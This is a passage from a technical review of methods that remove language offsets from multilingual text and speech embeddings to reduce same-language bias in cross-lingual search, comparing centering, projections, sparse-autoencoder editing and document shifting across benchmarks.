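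The second pattern fits the idea that subtraction is sensitive to a mean of the wrong length. With so many sentences, sampling error is very unlikely to be the cause, but an English mean may be too long or too short for other languages. Ren and colleagues caution that their scores cannot identify the mechanism. Their results make the shared mean a plausible cause of the harm in Liu and colleagues' experiment but don't confirm it, because none of their models is a plain masked-word encoder like mBERT. Among newer encoders, Jang and colleagues found that centering by language helped multilingual-e5-large but slightly hurt BGE-M3.

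A further result from Liu and colleagues suggests that shifting is not always safer than centering. They fine-tuned mBERT on English and applied it to other languages, computing each language's mean from about five million Wikipedia tokens. Both corrections generally helped the model label parts of speech, but only centering helped it analyse sentence structure. The comparison is not quite even, because centering was used during fine-tuning as well, while shifting was applied only at test time.

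### Correcting the spread as well as the mean

A language's vectors can differ from another's in how widely they spread along each dimension, as well as in their average. *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations* corrects both:

f′ = (f − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here f is a token's vector, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each of its dimensions, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The experiments covered two tasks, neither of which was search. In XNLI, a model trained in English and tested in other languages classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The second task is to score machine translations by comparing their word vectors with those of the original sentences. The scores are evaluated by how well they correlate with human ratings.

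Normalization raised mBERT's results by 1.9 points on XNLI and 1.7 points on translation scoring, averaged over all languages. XLM-R gained 2.5 points on XNLI and 27.1 on translation scoring. The larger gain only brought XLM-R to about mBERT's level, because its correlation with human ratings started at 12.9 out of 100, compared with 38.0 for mBERT.

XLM-R did so badly at first because its last layer gives nearly all words similar vectors. In a sample of 500 German–English translations and random word pairs, both kinds of pair had cosines close to 1. A large shared mean would produce this pattern, and so would a few dimensions with very large values. Normalization reduces both, so much of the gain probably came from making words easier to tell apart rather than from removing language offsets. The experiments never separate the mean from the variance, so they don't show which mattered. Using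 the last layer also inflates the gain. For German–English, the full set of corrections gained almost 30 points at XLM-R's last layer but under 15 at the layer before it.

The effect of batch size is another reason for doubt. The method computes μ and σ² from small batches during training, and on XNLI it worked best with batches of eight and less well with larger ones. Larger batches give better estimates of a language's mean, so they should have worked at least as well if removing that mean were the main benefit. Noise from small batches may have helped training in some other way.

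The same experiments compared normalization with re-mapping, which fine-tunes the encoder on translated text so that matching words get similar vectors. For mBERT, re-mapping alone produced larger gains than normalization, 5.2 points on XNLI and 7.6 on translation scoring. For XLM-R, it lowered XNLI by 0.2 points and raised translation scoring by 11.6, less than half of normalization's gain. Using both methods gave the best result on each task, with gains of 7.6 and 10.1 points for mBERT and 2.8 and 33.5 for XLM-R. As in the search experiments with the fitted projection, translated text produced gains that statistics from each language alone could not, though not for every encoder and task.

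### Centering in speech encoders

Speech encoders, which take recordings rather than text as input, offer a separate test of the additive hypothesis. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, examined nine encoders trained on audio without transcripts. They averaged each recording's vectors and trained a linear map from that average to the embedding of the matching English sentence in SONAR, a multilingual text encoder. They then checked whether the mapped vector was closest to the embedding of the right English sentence, so this too is search in a one-language pool.

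Krahn and Fosler-Lussier used 40 languages from FLEURS, a collection of Wikipedia-style sentences read by many speakers, and 48 from recordings of the New Testament, for 76 different languages in all. They trained some maps on the same language they tested them on, and others on every language except the test language. They ran these tests with and without subtracting each language's mean speech vector.

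Subtracting each language's mean should matter mainly for languages left out of training. A map trained on a language can compensate for that language's offset by adjusting a constant term. On a new language, the map has no such correction, so the offset shifts every recording in the same direction. If a constant offset is the main obstacle, subtracting the mean should make the map nearly as accurate on a new language as one trained on that language.

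On FLEURS, this happened for two of the encoders, w2v-BERT 2.0 and MMS-1B. Centering changed little for most of the others. With the largest OmniASR encoder, maps trained on other languages found the right sentence for 33% of recordings, against 30% for maps trained on the language itself, so there was no gap for centering to close. The maps trained on other languages may have done better because they had far more training data.

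Further training to transcribe speech raised accuracy sharply but made it depend on language again. One version of the same OmniASR encoder trained this way reached 82% with maps trained on the language and 57% with maps trained without it. Centering recovered part of the difference. Training that improves how well an encoder captures meaning can therefore also enlarge its language offsets.

Results differed on the Bible recordings, where each language has a single speaker. Subtracting the language's mean therefore also removes any constant effect of that speaker's voice and microphone. Maps trained on the language averaged 60% for XEUS, another of the encoders, against 33% on FLEURS. Even for WavLM Base+, which was trained only on English audio, they averaged 48%. Accuracy on left-out languages remained far lower, and centering improved it only slightly. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier conclude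 that the maps relied on regularities in each speaker's voice that a constant offset does not capture.

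## Finding and removing the subspace that carries language

Centering moves a language's vectors as a block. A projection instead deletes whatever each vector contains along a few directions that differ by language. If the columns of a matrix V are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the corrected vector is

e′ = e − V Vᵀe

The columns of V span the language subspace. Vᵀe measures how far e extends along each column, and multiplying by V turns those measurements back into a vector. Subtracting that vector from e leaves e′, which lies in the language-neutral subspace. Finding V requires text whose languages are known, but a program can then apply the same V to every vector without needing a language label, even when the vector represents a two-word question or a text that mixes languages.

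In the earlier example, the English offset is (2, 0, 0) and the German offset is (−2, 0, 0), so the language subspace is the first axis. Projecting it out sets the first entry of every vector to zero. The English question (2, 1, 0) and its German translation (−2, 1, 0) both become (0, 1, 0), just as they do after centering.

The two methods give different results when the offset varies. Suppose a German translation has only half the usual offset, so its vector is (−1, 1, 0). Centering subtracts the full offset and leaves (1, 1, 0), whose cosine with the centered question is 0.71. Projection still gives (0, 1, 0) and a cosine of 1, because it removes the offset whatever its size, as long as the direction stays the same.

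Projection also removes any meaning that lies along the deleted axis. Centering keeps texts with the meanings (0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 1) distinct, but projection turns both into (0, 0, 1). How much meaning a real encoder loses depends on how researchers choose the directions to remove.

### Where the language centroids lie

A small set of directions can capture language differences only if the offsets have some structure. Libovický and colleagues checked whether related languages have similar centroids. They grouped the centroids by cosine distance until there were as many groups as language families, then compared these groups with the real families. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match, mBERT scored 82.4 on average across its layers and XLM-R scored 69.3. A random grouping scored 62.1, so the pattern is clear in mBERT but fairly weak in XLM-R.

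Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, looked for the directions that carry language in the base version of XLM-R, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. They applied linear discriminant analysis to the model's vectors for web text in 88 languages. Given labelled groups of vectors, this method finds the axes along which the groups are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

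With languages as the groups, the first two axes placed related languages loosely together in the middle layers. In the early layers and the last one, languages clustered more by script. Projecting the vectors of layers five to nine onto the axes found at layer eight arranged the languages in almost the same way at each layer, so language occupies much the same directions across the middle layers.

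Chang and colleagues then used the same method to find axes for other properties. They could identify a token's position in a text from the position axes without knowing its language. This is unsurprising, because XLM-R adds the same position signal to its input in every language. Part of speech is a better test because the input doesn't label it. Vectors for nouns, verbs and adjectives formed separate groups regardless of language, and the part-of-speech axes were fairly stable from the first layer to the tenth.

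The axes that encode position and part of speech are often perpendicular to the language axes, so deleting the language axes should leave that information mostly intact. However, the evidence comes from plots, and Chang and colleagues point out that any two small subspaces are likely to be nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. Their sample may also make languages look more alike than they are, because 52 of the 88 are Indo-European.

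The plots also show a drawback of projection. Texts in the same language are spread widely along the language axes, so deleting one of these axes removes differences between those texts as well as differences between languages.

### Whether languages vary in the same directions

Centering assumes that languages look alike once their means coincide. To test this, Chang and colleagues described each language by its mean token vector and the directions in which its vectors vary most. They kept enough directions to cover most of the variance, with a median of 335 out of 768. They then replaced each vector x in language A with

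x′ = V(A) V(A)ᵀ (x − c(A)) + c(A)

This projection keeps the chosen directions and discards the others. XLM-R predicted masked words almost as well after the projection, so these directions contain most of the information needed to predict words in the language.

Replacing language A's mean and directions with another language's made the model's predictions much worse. Replacing only the directions and keeping A's mean made predictions only moderately worse in the middle layers than using A's own directions, so the difference in means accounts for much of the worsening.

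A direct comparison of how each language's vectors spread around their mean supports the same conclusion. In layers six to eleven, the average difference in spread between two languages was no larger than the effect of rotating one language's directions by less than five degrees or stretching them by a factor of less than 1.6. For Spanish and Chinese at layer eight, the equivalent rotation was two degrees.

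Two languages' vectors can form clouds of the same shape but arrange meanings differently within them. If a cloud is equally wide in two directions, swapping those directions leaves its shape unchanged but moves the texts within it. Chang and colleagues also warn that an axis may encode different features in two languages even when their vectors have the same distribution along it. Their result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that a projection fitted to translations fixed most of the search errors that centering left in mBERT.

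### Removing each language's own main directions

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) proposed Language Information Removal (LIR) in *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias*. LIR takes 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in one language and stacks their embeddings as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which the rows extend furthest, and LIR removes the first r of these from every vector in that language. Because each language has its own directions, LIR needs a language label, as centering does.

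The decomposition works on vectors that still contain their mean. For any direction v of length 1,

average of (v · e)² = variance along v + (v · c)²

where c is the language's centroid. When the centroid is long, as in multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the second term dominates, so the first direction points almost along the centroid. Removing one direction is then close to removing the centroid, including the shared mean, along with any variation in the same direction.

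Once the mean direction is gone, the next directions are mostly those along which texts in the same language differ from one another. Some of those differences are in subject or style. Because LIR processes each language separately, it cannot distinguish a direction that separates languages from one that separates topics.

Yang and colleagues found this limitation on LAReQA, the benchmark with mixed-language pools, using versions of mBERT trained to match questions with answers. One version, trained only on pairs in the same language, had a strong same-language bias, and removing one direction nearly doubled its score. Another version, X-Y, was trained on pairs in different languages and had little bias to remove. Removing one direction lowered its score from 62.6 to 59.5 out of 100, and removing four lowered it to 56.5. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main directions of a well-aligned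 encoder also carry meaning that search needs.

Tests within a single language lead to a similar but weaker conclusion. On nine sentence tasks, with classifiers trained and tested in the same language, removing one direction from mBERT's vectors lowered the English average from 80.8 to 80.4. Removing two directions raised the averages for German, Spanish, French and Chinese by between 0.1 and 0.6 points. The changes are small, but differences between languages cannot cause them because each task involves only one language.

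Removing separate directions for each language can also take different parts of the meaning from a sentence and its translation, because an English sentence loses the main English directions while its German translation loses the main German ones. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this mismatch is modest in the middle layers of XLM-R, where languages vary in similar directions.

### Removing the directions along which centroids differ

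Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, compared all the languages at once. Their method, LSAR, uses only the language centroids, which they computed from 10,000 web sentences per language. For L languages, LSAR places the L centroids side by side as the columns of a matrix M and solves

minimise ‖M − μ1ᵀ − VΓᵀ‖², with μ at right angles to every column of V

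The vector μ is the component that all the centroids share, and 1 is a column of L ones, which gives every language the same μ. The r columns of V are the language directions, and Γ lists each language's position along them. The double bars stand for the sum of squared entries, so the aim is to reproduce the centroids as closely as possible.

The computation has three steps:

1. Average the centroids and subtract this average from each one.
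2. Take a singular value decomposition of the result and keep the first r directions.
3. Adjust μ until it is at right angles to those directions, and recompute V.

Step 3 changes how the formula divides the centroids between μ and V but leaves the subspace spanned by V unchanged. The removed directions are therefore the main ones along which the centroids vary around their average.

Two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane, so L centroids differ in at most L−1 directions. With r = L−1, the formula reproduces the centroids exactly, and the projection moves them all to μ, so the languages have the same mean, as after a centroid shift into a common language. LSAR does this without a language label for each text. Unlike centering, it keeps the shared component μ and deletes the variation of individual texts along the removed directions.

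Xie and colleagues compared LSAR with centering and LIR on Tatoeba, the translation-matching test in which each pool of candidate sentences is in one language. They used 36 languages plus English, so LSAR removed 36 directions, under 5% of the 768 in mBERT. XLM is an older encoder trained by masked-word prediction on Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of sentences matched correctly, averaged over the 36 languages.

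| Encoder | Uncorrected | Centered | LIR, 1 direction | LIR, 15 directions | LSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 37.5 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| XLM | 28.1 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 31.7 | 33.2 |
| XLM-R | 57.7 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 65.1 |

LSAR did best for all three encoders. It raised mBERT's score in every language, with the largest gain in Malayalam, from 17.9% to 36.8%, but it removed only about 11% of mBERT's errors overall and 17% of XLM-R's. The scores of LaBSE, which was trained on translations, hardly changed under any method.

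Xie and colleagues chose the number of directions for LIR and LSAR by test-set scores. This probably gave LSAR no unfair advantage, because its best setting was also the largest possible, L−1. LIR was harder to tune. It scored best with 17 directions for mBERT and XLM and 14 for XLM-R, but on LAReQA, where LSAR also did best, LIR worked better with one direction than with several.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment with mBERT, centering lowered Tatoeba accuracy in Arabic and Vietnamese. Xie and colleagues started from the same uncorrected scores, but centering raised them from 24.5% to 27.3% in Arabic and from 61.0% to 62.2% in Vietnamese. Both experiments removed the shared mean, so removing it cannot by itself explain the drop in Liu and colleagues' results. A badly placed centroid is the more likely cause, because Liu and colleagues averaged token embeddings while Xie and colleagues averaged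 sentence embeddings. However, the two groups also drew their means from different texts, which could have contributed to the difference.

In XLM, however, centering lowered accuracy in 24 of the 36 languages even with sentence averages. Centering reduced Thai accuracy from 27.7% to 18.4%, whereas LSAR raised it to 32.7%. LSAR may have done better because it keeps the shared component or because it removes offsets that vary from text to text. Bringing the centroids together without deleting any directions would distinguish these explanations, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

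Their method may also work less well for languages left out of the sample, because V contains only the differences between the sampled languages, and another language's offset may point partly in other directions. The projection might still remove much of that offset when the sample includes a close relative, since related languages tend to have similar centroids.

### What LSAR removes

Xie and colleagues measured how strongly the Tatoeba embeddings group by language. They used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the embeddings into as many groups as there were languages, then compared the groups with the true languages. A score of 0 means the groups are unrelated to language, and 1 means they match the languages perfectly.

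| Encoder | Uncorrected | Centered | LIR, 1 direction | LSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| XLM | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| XLM-R | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

LSAR reduced clustering by language the most. The clustering that remains after centering may come from slightly inaccurate centroids, because Xie and colleagues computed them from web text and applied them to Tatoeba's short sentences. A projection can remove these errors if they lie along the directions it projects out.

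Weaker clustering does not guarantee better search. Centering more than halved XLM's clustering score but lowered its search accuracy. In XLM-R, it barely reduced the clustering score but raised search accuracy by 3.4 points. K-means detects only the main groupings in the data, so a trained probe might still identify the language even when the score is low.

To find out what the removed part encodes, Xie and colleagues plotted it along its two main directions in mBERT, and the languages grouped by family. They then averaged the removed part for each language and measured the cosine between that average and the English one. The cosine correlated with the language's syntactic similarity to English, according to the URIEL database of linguistic features, at 0.69 in mBERT, 0.64 in XLM and 0.75 in XLM-R. For the part that LSAR keeps, the correlations were −0.27, 0.22 and 0.13.

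Xie and colleagues conclude that the subspace mainly encodes syntax, but the correlations cannot establish this, because languages with syntax similar to English often share its family, script or vocabulary too. They report that syntax gave the strongest correlation of the feature types in URIEL, but they give no figures for the others. The weak correlations in the remaining part are almost inevitable, because LSAR gives all the languages the same mean there, so the averages can differ only through small errors or a change of text.

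The effect on meaning is easier to judge from a classification task. Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on English product reviews and tested it on reviews in English, German, French and Japanese. LSAR raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 81.3% with XLM-R's eleventh layer, and from 79.8% to 88.5% with the last layer, mostly because Japanese rose from 67.1% to 86.0%. English accuracy hardly changed at either layer, so the removed directions contained little that the classifier needed to judge whether a review was favourable.

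### Finding language directions with repeated probes

A linear probe can also find the subspace, since its weight vectors point in directions that help identify the language. Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection in *It's not Greek to mBERT*. This algorithm trains a linear probe to predict the language, deletes the directions the probe used, and trains a new probe on what remains. Each round can find language information that the previous probe did not use.

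They ran 20 rounds on tokens from TED talk transcripts in 15 languages. The probes' weight vectors span the language subspace, and the directions orthogonal to it form the language-neutral subspace. A linear probe for 15 languages has up to 15 weight vectors, so 20 rounds could remove up to 300 of mBERT's 768 directions, while LSAR would remove at most 14 for the same languages. Repeated probing may therefore remove much more than the differences between centroids. As with LSAR, the finished projection can be applied without a language label.

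Gonen and colleagues split mBERT's last-layer hidden vectors in this way, along with its output embeddings, which represent the words it can predict. They then clustered the vectors and measured how well the clusters matched the languages, where 100% is a perfect match.

| Vectors | Full space | Language subspace | Language-neutral subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output embeddings | 35.5% | 61.8% | 11.5% |
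| Last layer | 80.5% | 90.4% | 11.4% |

The last layer separates languages much more sharply than the output embeddings do. It even separates the transcripts from Taiwan and mainland China, which overlap in the output embeddings. Gonen and colleagues suggest that the last layer may reflect subtler cues, such as topic or sentence structure. If so, some of what the probes remove is subject matter that happens to differ between the samples.

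They also checked whether the language-neutral part still encodes word meaning. They took the last-layer vectors of 6,000 tokens in English sentences and listed the ten words that mBERT rated most likely for each. The share of English words in these lists fell from 78% to 41% after they projected both the hidden vectors and the output embeddings. For "mother", the new list included the Dutch "moeder" and the Russian "мать".

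Such a fall could also result from damage that makes the predictions random. To test this, Gonen and colleagues compared each predicted word with the original word using a separate set of cross-lingual word vectors. The average cosine similarity fell only from 0.47 to 0.44, so the new predictions were nearly as close in meaning to the original words as the old predictions were. Deleting the same number of random directions would strengthen the comparison by showing how much a projection of this size changes the predictions on its own.

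### Switching off features in a sparse autoencoder

*LANGSAE EDITING*, from January 2026, trains a network called a sparse autoencoder instead of searching for directions. The network learns to rebuild each embedding from a small share of a very large set of features. Ideally, language and meaning fall on different features, so a program can switch off the language features without harming the meaning.

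The experiment uses multilingual-e5-large, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder has 262,144 features, of which at most 4,096 can be active for one text. The researchers trained it on 96 million passages in ten languages and counted how often each feature was active in each language. They called a feature frequent in a language if it was active in at least 99.9% of the passages in that language.

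To edit a text's embedding, the program computes the embedding's features and sets to zero those frequent only in the text's language and those frequent in two or more languages. It then rebuilds the embedding from the remaining features and scales it to length 1. The method needs a language label for every question and document because the features frequent in only one language differ by language.

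The tests use mixed-language pools of translated reading passages from Belebele and XQuAD. Each question has ten correct passages in Belebele and six in XQuAD, one per language. The table shows a 0-to-1 score for the top twenty results, averaged over the question languages. All-but-the-Top is a simpler correction that removes the main directions of the whole collection without regard to language.

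| Vectors | Belebele | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| All-but-the-Top | 0.539 | 0.716 |
| Rebuilt with no features switched off | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| Rebuilt with language features switched off | 0.653 | 0.861 |

Almost all of the gain comes from switching off features, since rebuilding alone adds less than 0.01. On Belebele, the score for Chinese questions rose most, from 0.340 to 0.695, while the score for Russian questions rose only from 0.274 to 0.277. For Chinese questions, the average number of irrelevant Chinese passages in the top twenty fell from 17.0 to 5.3, and the number of correct passages rose from about 2.6 to 6.8 out of a possible ten.

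Switching off only the features that are frequent in one language lowered the Belebele average to 0.518, below the uncorrected score. One reason may be that related languages share features. A feature frequent in Chinese and Japanese but rare elsewhere would help to separate languages, but it counts as shared and so stays on. *LANGSAE EDITING* similarly suggests that many shared features reflect a common script or word pieces.

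The method also depends heavily on the 99.9% threshold. Lowering it to 99.7% reduced the Belebele average to 0.482, and lowering it to 99.5% reduced the average to 0.087. A slightly lower threshold switches off many more features, including some needed for search. The feature counts also came only from passages of at least 250 tokens, so the threshold may suit long documents better than short questions.

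It is unclear whether the autoencoder improves on centering. If a feature is active in nearly every text of a language and its strength varies little, it adds a similar vector to each embedding. Switching it off is then almost the same as subtracting a constant, as centering does. *LANGSAE EDITING* does not test centering. In Jang and colleagues' experiments on other mixed-language collections, a centroid shift raised the same encoder's average by 0.114, close to the autoencoder's gain of 0.117 on Belebele. The shift uses one vector of 1,024 numbers per language, while the autoencoder's first layer alone has about 268 million weights.

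The gains were much smaller with a second encoder, jina-embeddings-v3. Its average rose from 0.540 to 0.543 on Belebele and from 0.741 to 0.756 on XQuAD. Most of the XQuAD gain came from rebuilding the embeddings, and switching off language features added only about 0.003 on each benchmark. The two encoders had nearly the same uncorrected average on Belebele, so a low score in a mixed-language pool alone doesn't mean that removing language features will help.

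## Results when searching a collection of many languages

Same-language bias appears only when the search pool contains candidates in several languages. Roy and colleagues built LAReQA to measure the bias in such a pool.

### Measuring the bias with LAReQA

XQuAD-R, the larger of LAReQA's two sets, is based on 240 English paragraphs and 1,190 questions about them, all professionally translated into ten other languages. Roy and colleagues split the paragraphs into sentences, which gave about 13,000 candidate answers. A sentence is correct if it contains the answer, whatever its language. The other set, MLQA-R, covers seven languages and has two to four correct answers per question.

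The score is mean average precision. For each correct answer, it takes the share of correct answers among the results down to that point, then averages these shares. An encoder that ranks all eleven correct answers above all other results scores 1. If it ranks the answer in the question's language first but places the other ten far down the list, it scores little more than 1/11, or 0.09.

Roy and colleagues trained several versions of mBERT to match questions with answers, using either about 80,000 English pairs or machine translations of those pairs into all 11 languages. The last column of the table gives the XQuAD-R scores when the pool contains only sentences in the question's language. Each question then has one correct answer instead of eleven, so these scores can be compared with each other but not with those in the other columns.

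| Version | Training pairs | XQuAD-R | MLQA-R | Question's language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En-En | English | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| X-X | Same language, batches mix languages | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| X-X-mono | Same language, one language per batch | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| X-Y | Question and answer in any two languages | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Translate-Test | English, with all test text translated into English | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

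X-X's training explains why it has the lowest score in the mixed pool but nearly the highest in the one-language pool. Each training step compares 64 pairs, so a question has one right answer and 63 wrong ones. The right answer is always in the question's language, but about ten in eleven of the wrong ones are in other languages, so the network can rule out some 57 of them by language alone. Training therefore rewards it for keeping languages apart. X-X-mono learned from exactly the same pairs, and the only change was that each batch contained a single language. Language then couldn't help identify the right answer, and the mixed-pool score more than doubled.

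Roy and colleagues checked this explanation by removing one correct answer from the pool. X-X scored 0.23 when the removed answer was in a random other language and 0.15 when it was in the question's language. X-Y scored 0.65 and 0.64. A linear classifier also distinguished English from Chinese vectors with 99.2% accuracy for X-X but only 54.0% for X-Y, which is close to guessing.

However, X-Y scored lowest in the one-language pool. Roy and colleagues left open whether strong alignment always lowers one-language performance or whether better training could prevent this.

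### How much centering repairs

Xie and colleagues applied centering and the two projection methods, LIR and LSAR, to En-En and X-X without further training. The table gives mean average precision on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Vectors | XQuAD-R, En-En | XQuAD-R, X-X | MLQA-R, En-En | MLQA-R, X-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 28.6 | 23.4 | 35.7 | 26.2 |
| Centered | 35.4 | 44.7 | 35.4 | 42.1 |
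| LIR, 1 direction | 37.7 | 44.3 | 38.0 | 42.0 |
| LSAR | 41.1 | 45.9 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Centering nearly doubled X-X's score on XQuAD-R. It closed about three-quarters of the gap to X-X-mono, which differs from X-X only in how its training batches were composed. Much of the harm from mixed batches therefore behaves like a constant offset for each language, which a single subtraction can undo.

En-En gained less, and centering slightly lowered its score on MLQA-R. Xie and colleagues computed the centroids from web text for the scores above. When they used Wikipedia instead, centering raised En-En's MLQA-R score by 0.2 points.

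LSAR did best throughout, but only when it removed its full set of directions. Removing only the three strongest raised X-X's score on XQuAD-R to just 31.5, so a few directions do not capture the offsets of 11 languages.

Xie and colleagues also tested X-X on pools with a single correct answer, which separates search within a language from search across languages. LSAR raised the average from 5.9 to 23.8 when the answer was in another language and lowered it from 84.6 to 81.6 when the answer was in the question's language. The gain was much larger than the loss, but the two averages still differed by almost 58 points. X-Y exceeded 40 for most language pairs in the same test.

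The way the centroids were computed may explain some of the remaining gap. Xie and colleagues computed them from individual web sentences, whereas LAReQA's encoders process each candidate sentence together with its paragraph. A centroid estimated from short texts may not fit these longer inputs.

### Shifting the documents in newer encoders

LAReQA's encoders date from 2020. In June 2026, Jang and colleagues tested a correction called SHIFT on six newer ones, three of them built from language models that generate text. It is a centroid shift of the documents alone, with an adjustable strength α:

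d′ = d − αV

Here V is the offset of the document's language relative to the question's, estimated from translated passages. Setting α = 1 gives a full centroid shift, and smaller values move the documents part of the way. Documents in the question's language do not move. The program applies the correction once, when it builds the index, so the correction adds no work at search time.

The four benchmarks are Belebele in 14 languages, XQuAD in eight, MLQA in seven and MultiEuP-v2 in six. MultiEuP-v2 uses topics from the European Parliament as questions and the speeches on each topic as correct documents. For English questions, the table gives the score for the top twenty results, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the four benchmarks. Jang and colleagues tried centering and LIR on only three of the encoders.

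| Encoder | Uncorrected | Centered | LIR, 1 direction | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.633 | 0.721 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
| embeddinggemma-300m | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.711 | 0.717 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 0.737 | – | – | 0.752 |
| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 0.608 | – | – | 0.618 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.721 | – | – | 0.725 |

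The shift raised every encoder's average score, but only multilingual-e5-large gained more than 0.015. The llama-nemotron encoder started with a lower score than multilingual-e5-large and gained a tenth as much, so a low starting score did not guarantee a large gain.

An overall score can hide same-language bias when many of the correct documents are in the question's language. Jang and colleagues therefore also measured recall on the other languages alone, which is the share of correct documents in those languages that rank in the top twenty. On MultiEuP-v2, where about eight of the twenty correct speeches per topic are in English, multilingual-e5-large retrieved 30% of all correct speeches but under 10% of those in other languages. The shift raised recall on the other languages to 27%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this recall rose from 0.540 to 0.694 for multilingual-e5-large and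 from 0.684 to 0.689 for BGE-M3.

For one Belebele question about animals, uncorrected multilingual-e5-large ranked the right English passage first, followed by four English passages about primate diets, insect wings, wildlife photography and plants. After the shift, the top five results were all versions of the right passage, in Chinese, English, French, Indonesian and Portuguese.

### Why centering hurt BGE-M3

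Centering lowered BGE-M3's average from 0.715 to 0.703, while the shift raised it to 0.717. Jang and colleagues suggest that removing global language components can also remove meaning when an encoder's languages are already well aligned.

Both methods used averages from the same collection of translated passages, and the shift ran at full strength for BGE-M3. They should therefore differ only in whether they keep the English centroid, so the gap of 0.014 between their scores comes from removing that centroid.

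Most of the harm appeared on the translated benchmarks. Centering cost BGE-M3 0.025 on Belebele but only 0.001 on MultiEuP-v2.

For multilingual-e5-large, centering gained 0.088 and the shift gained 0.104. This comparison is less fair because Jang and colleagues tuned the strength of the shift for this encoder but gave centering no adjustable strength.

### Questions in Chinese, Vietnamese and Hindi

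Jang and colleagues repeated the test on four encoders with questions in three other languages, each time shifting the document embeddings towards the language of the questions. The table shows scores before and after the shift, averaged over Belebele, MLQA and XQuAD.

| Encoder | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.722 → 0.834 | 0.365 → 0.751 | 0.567 → 0.802 | 0.548 → 0.775 |
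| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 0.817 → 0.830 | 0.792 → 0.808 | 0.569 → 0.753 | 0.515 → 0.633 |
| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 0.713 → 0.719 | 0.650 → 0.690 | 0.561 → 0.656 | 0.660 → 0.691 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.801 → 0.803 | 0.771 → 0.779 | 0.777 → 0.782 | 0.749 → 0.754 |

The score of multilingual-e5-large more than doubled for Chinese questions. On MLQA, the uncorrected encoder found 6% of the correct passages in other languages, and the shift raised this to 48%.

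Tests with English questions can badly understate the bias. The gte-Qwen2 encoder looks almost unbiased in English and Chinese, but the shift added 0.184 for Vietnamese and 0.118 for Hindi. BGE-M3 gained little in any language. On MLQA, its recall on other languages rose by at most 0.016, though Jang and colleagues describe these gains as substantial.

A further experiment mixed questions from all the languages and moved the documents towards English. For multilingual-e5-large, the average over the four benchmarks rose from 0.521 to 0.695. Moving the questions as well gave 0.696. The additive hypothesis predicts this small difference, because the documents share one offset once they have been moved.

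### Choosing the strength of the shift

Jang and colleagues tried ten values of α and kept the one with the highest average score for each encoder on the same four benchmarks with English questions. The best value was 1.0 for five encoders and 0.6 for multilingual-e5-large. Choosing a setting on the evaluation data tends to inflate the result. This risk is small for the five encoders, because 1.0 is the obvious default. It is larger for multilingual-e5-large, although Jang and colleagues report that every value they tried beat the uncorrected vectors.

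The value of 0.6 works less well than a full shift when the questions are in many languages. When Jang and colleagues tested automatic language labels, they used 0.6 with the true labels for comparison, and in that setting multilingual-e5-large averaged 0.654 over the four benchmarks. Fully shifting the documents gave 0.695 in the experiment with mixed questions, where the uncorrected scores are identical. A partial shift towards English leaves part of each document's own offset in place, so Chinese documents can still have an advantage when the question is in Chinese.

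Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of the shift for one language at a time while holding the others fixed. As the shift for Chinese grew, more of the correct Chinese documents reached the top twenty, but overall recall eventually fell. They interpreted the increase in correct Chinese documents as evidence that the estimated offset points in the right direction. This is weak evidence, because a stronger shift brings all Chinese documents, including irrelevant ones, closer to an English question. The fall in overall recall is consistent with Chinese documents displacing correct ones in other languages.

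Errors in the language labels mattered less than the strength, costing at most 0.018 on any of the four benchmarks.

### Documents that are not translations

Belebele and XQuAD consist of translated passages, and MLQA's passages come from Wikipedia articles that share translated sentences. The offsets also come from translations. These conditions favour the method because the documents in different languages cover the same subjects, and every or nearly every language has a correct answer.

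MultiEuP-v2 is a harder test because its documents are separate speeches on a common topic. The shift raised multilingual-e5-large's score on it from 0.367 to 0.442, a gain not much smaller than those on Belebele and XQuAD. The effect therefore does not come entirely from the use of translated test passages.

The gains were smaller on NeuCLIR 2023, which pairs English questions with documents in other languages. Jang and colleagues tested on its Chinese and Russian documents using the strengths they had already chosen, which makes this a fairer check. The average score over the six encoders rose from 0.473 to 0.484. Multilingual-e5-large gained 0.039 and gte-Qwen2 gained 0.015, while llama-nemotron did not change and BGE-M3 lost 0.002.

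The gain is likely to be smaller here because the pool contains no English documents to displace the others in the ranking. The shift can correct only an imbalance between Chinese and Russian documents, or distortions that an offset causes in the ranking within each language.

### Which current retrievers still favour the question's language

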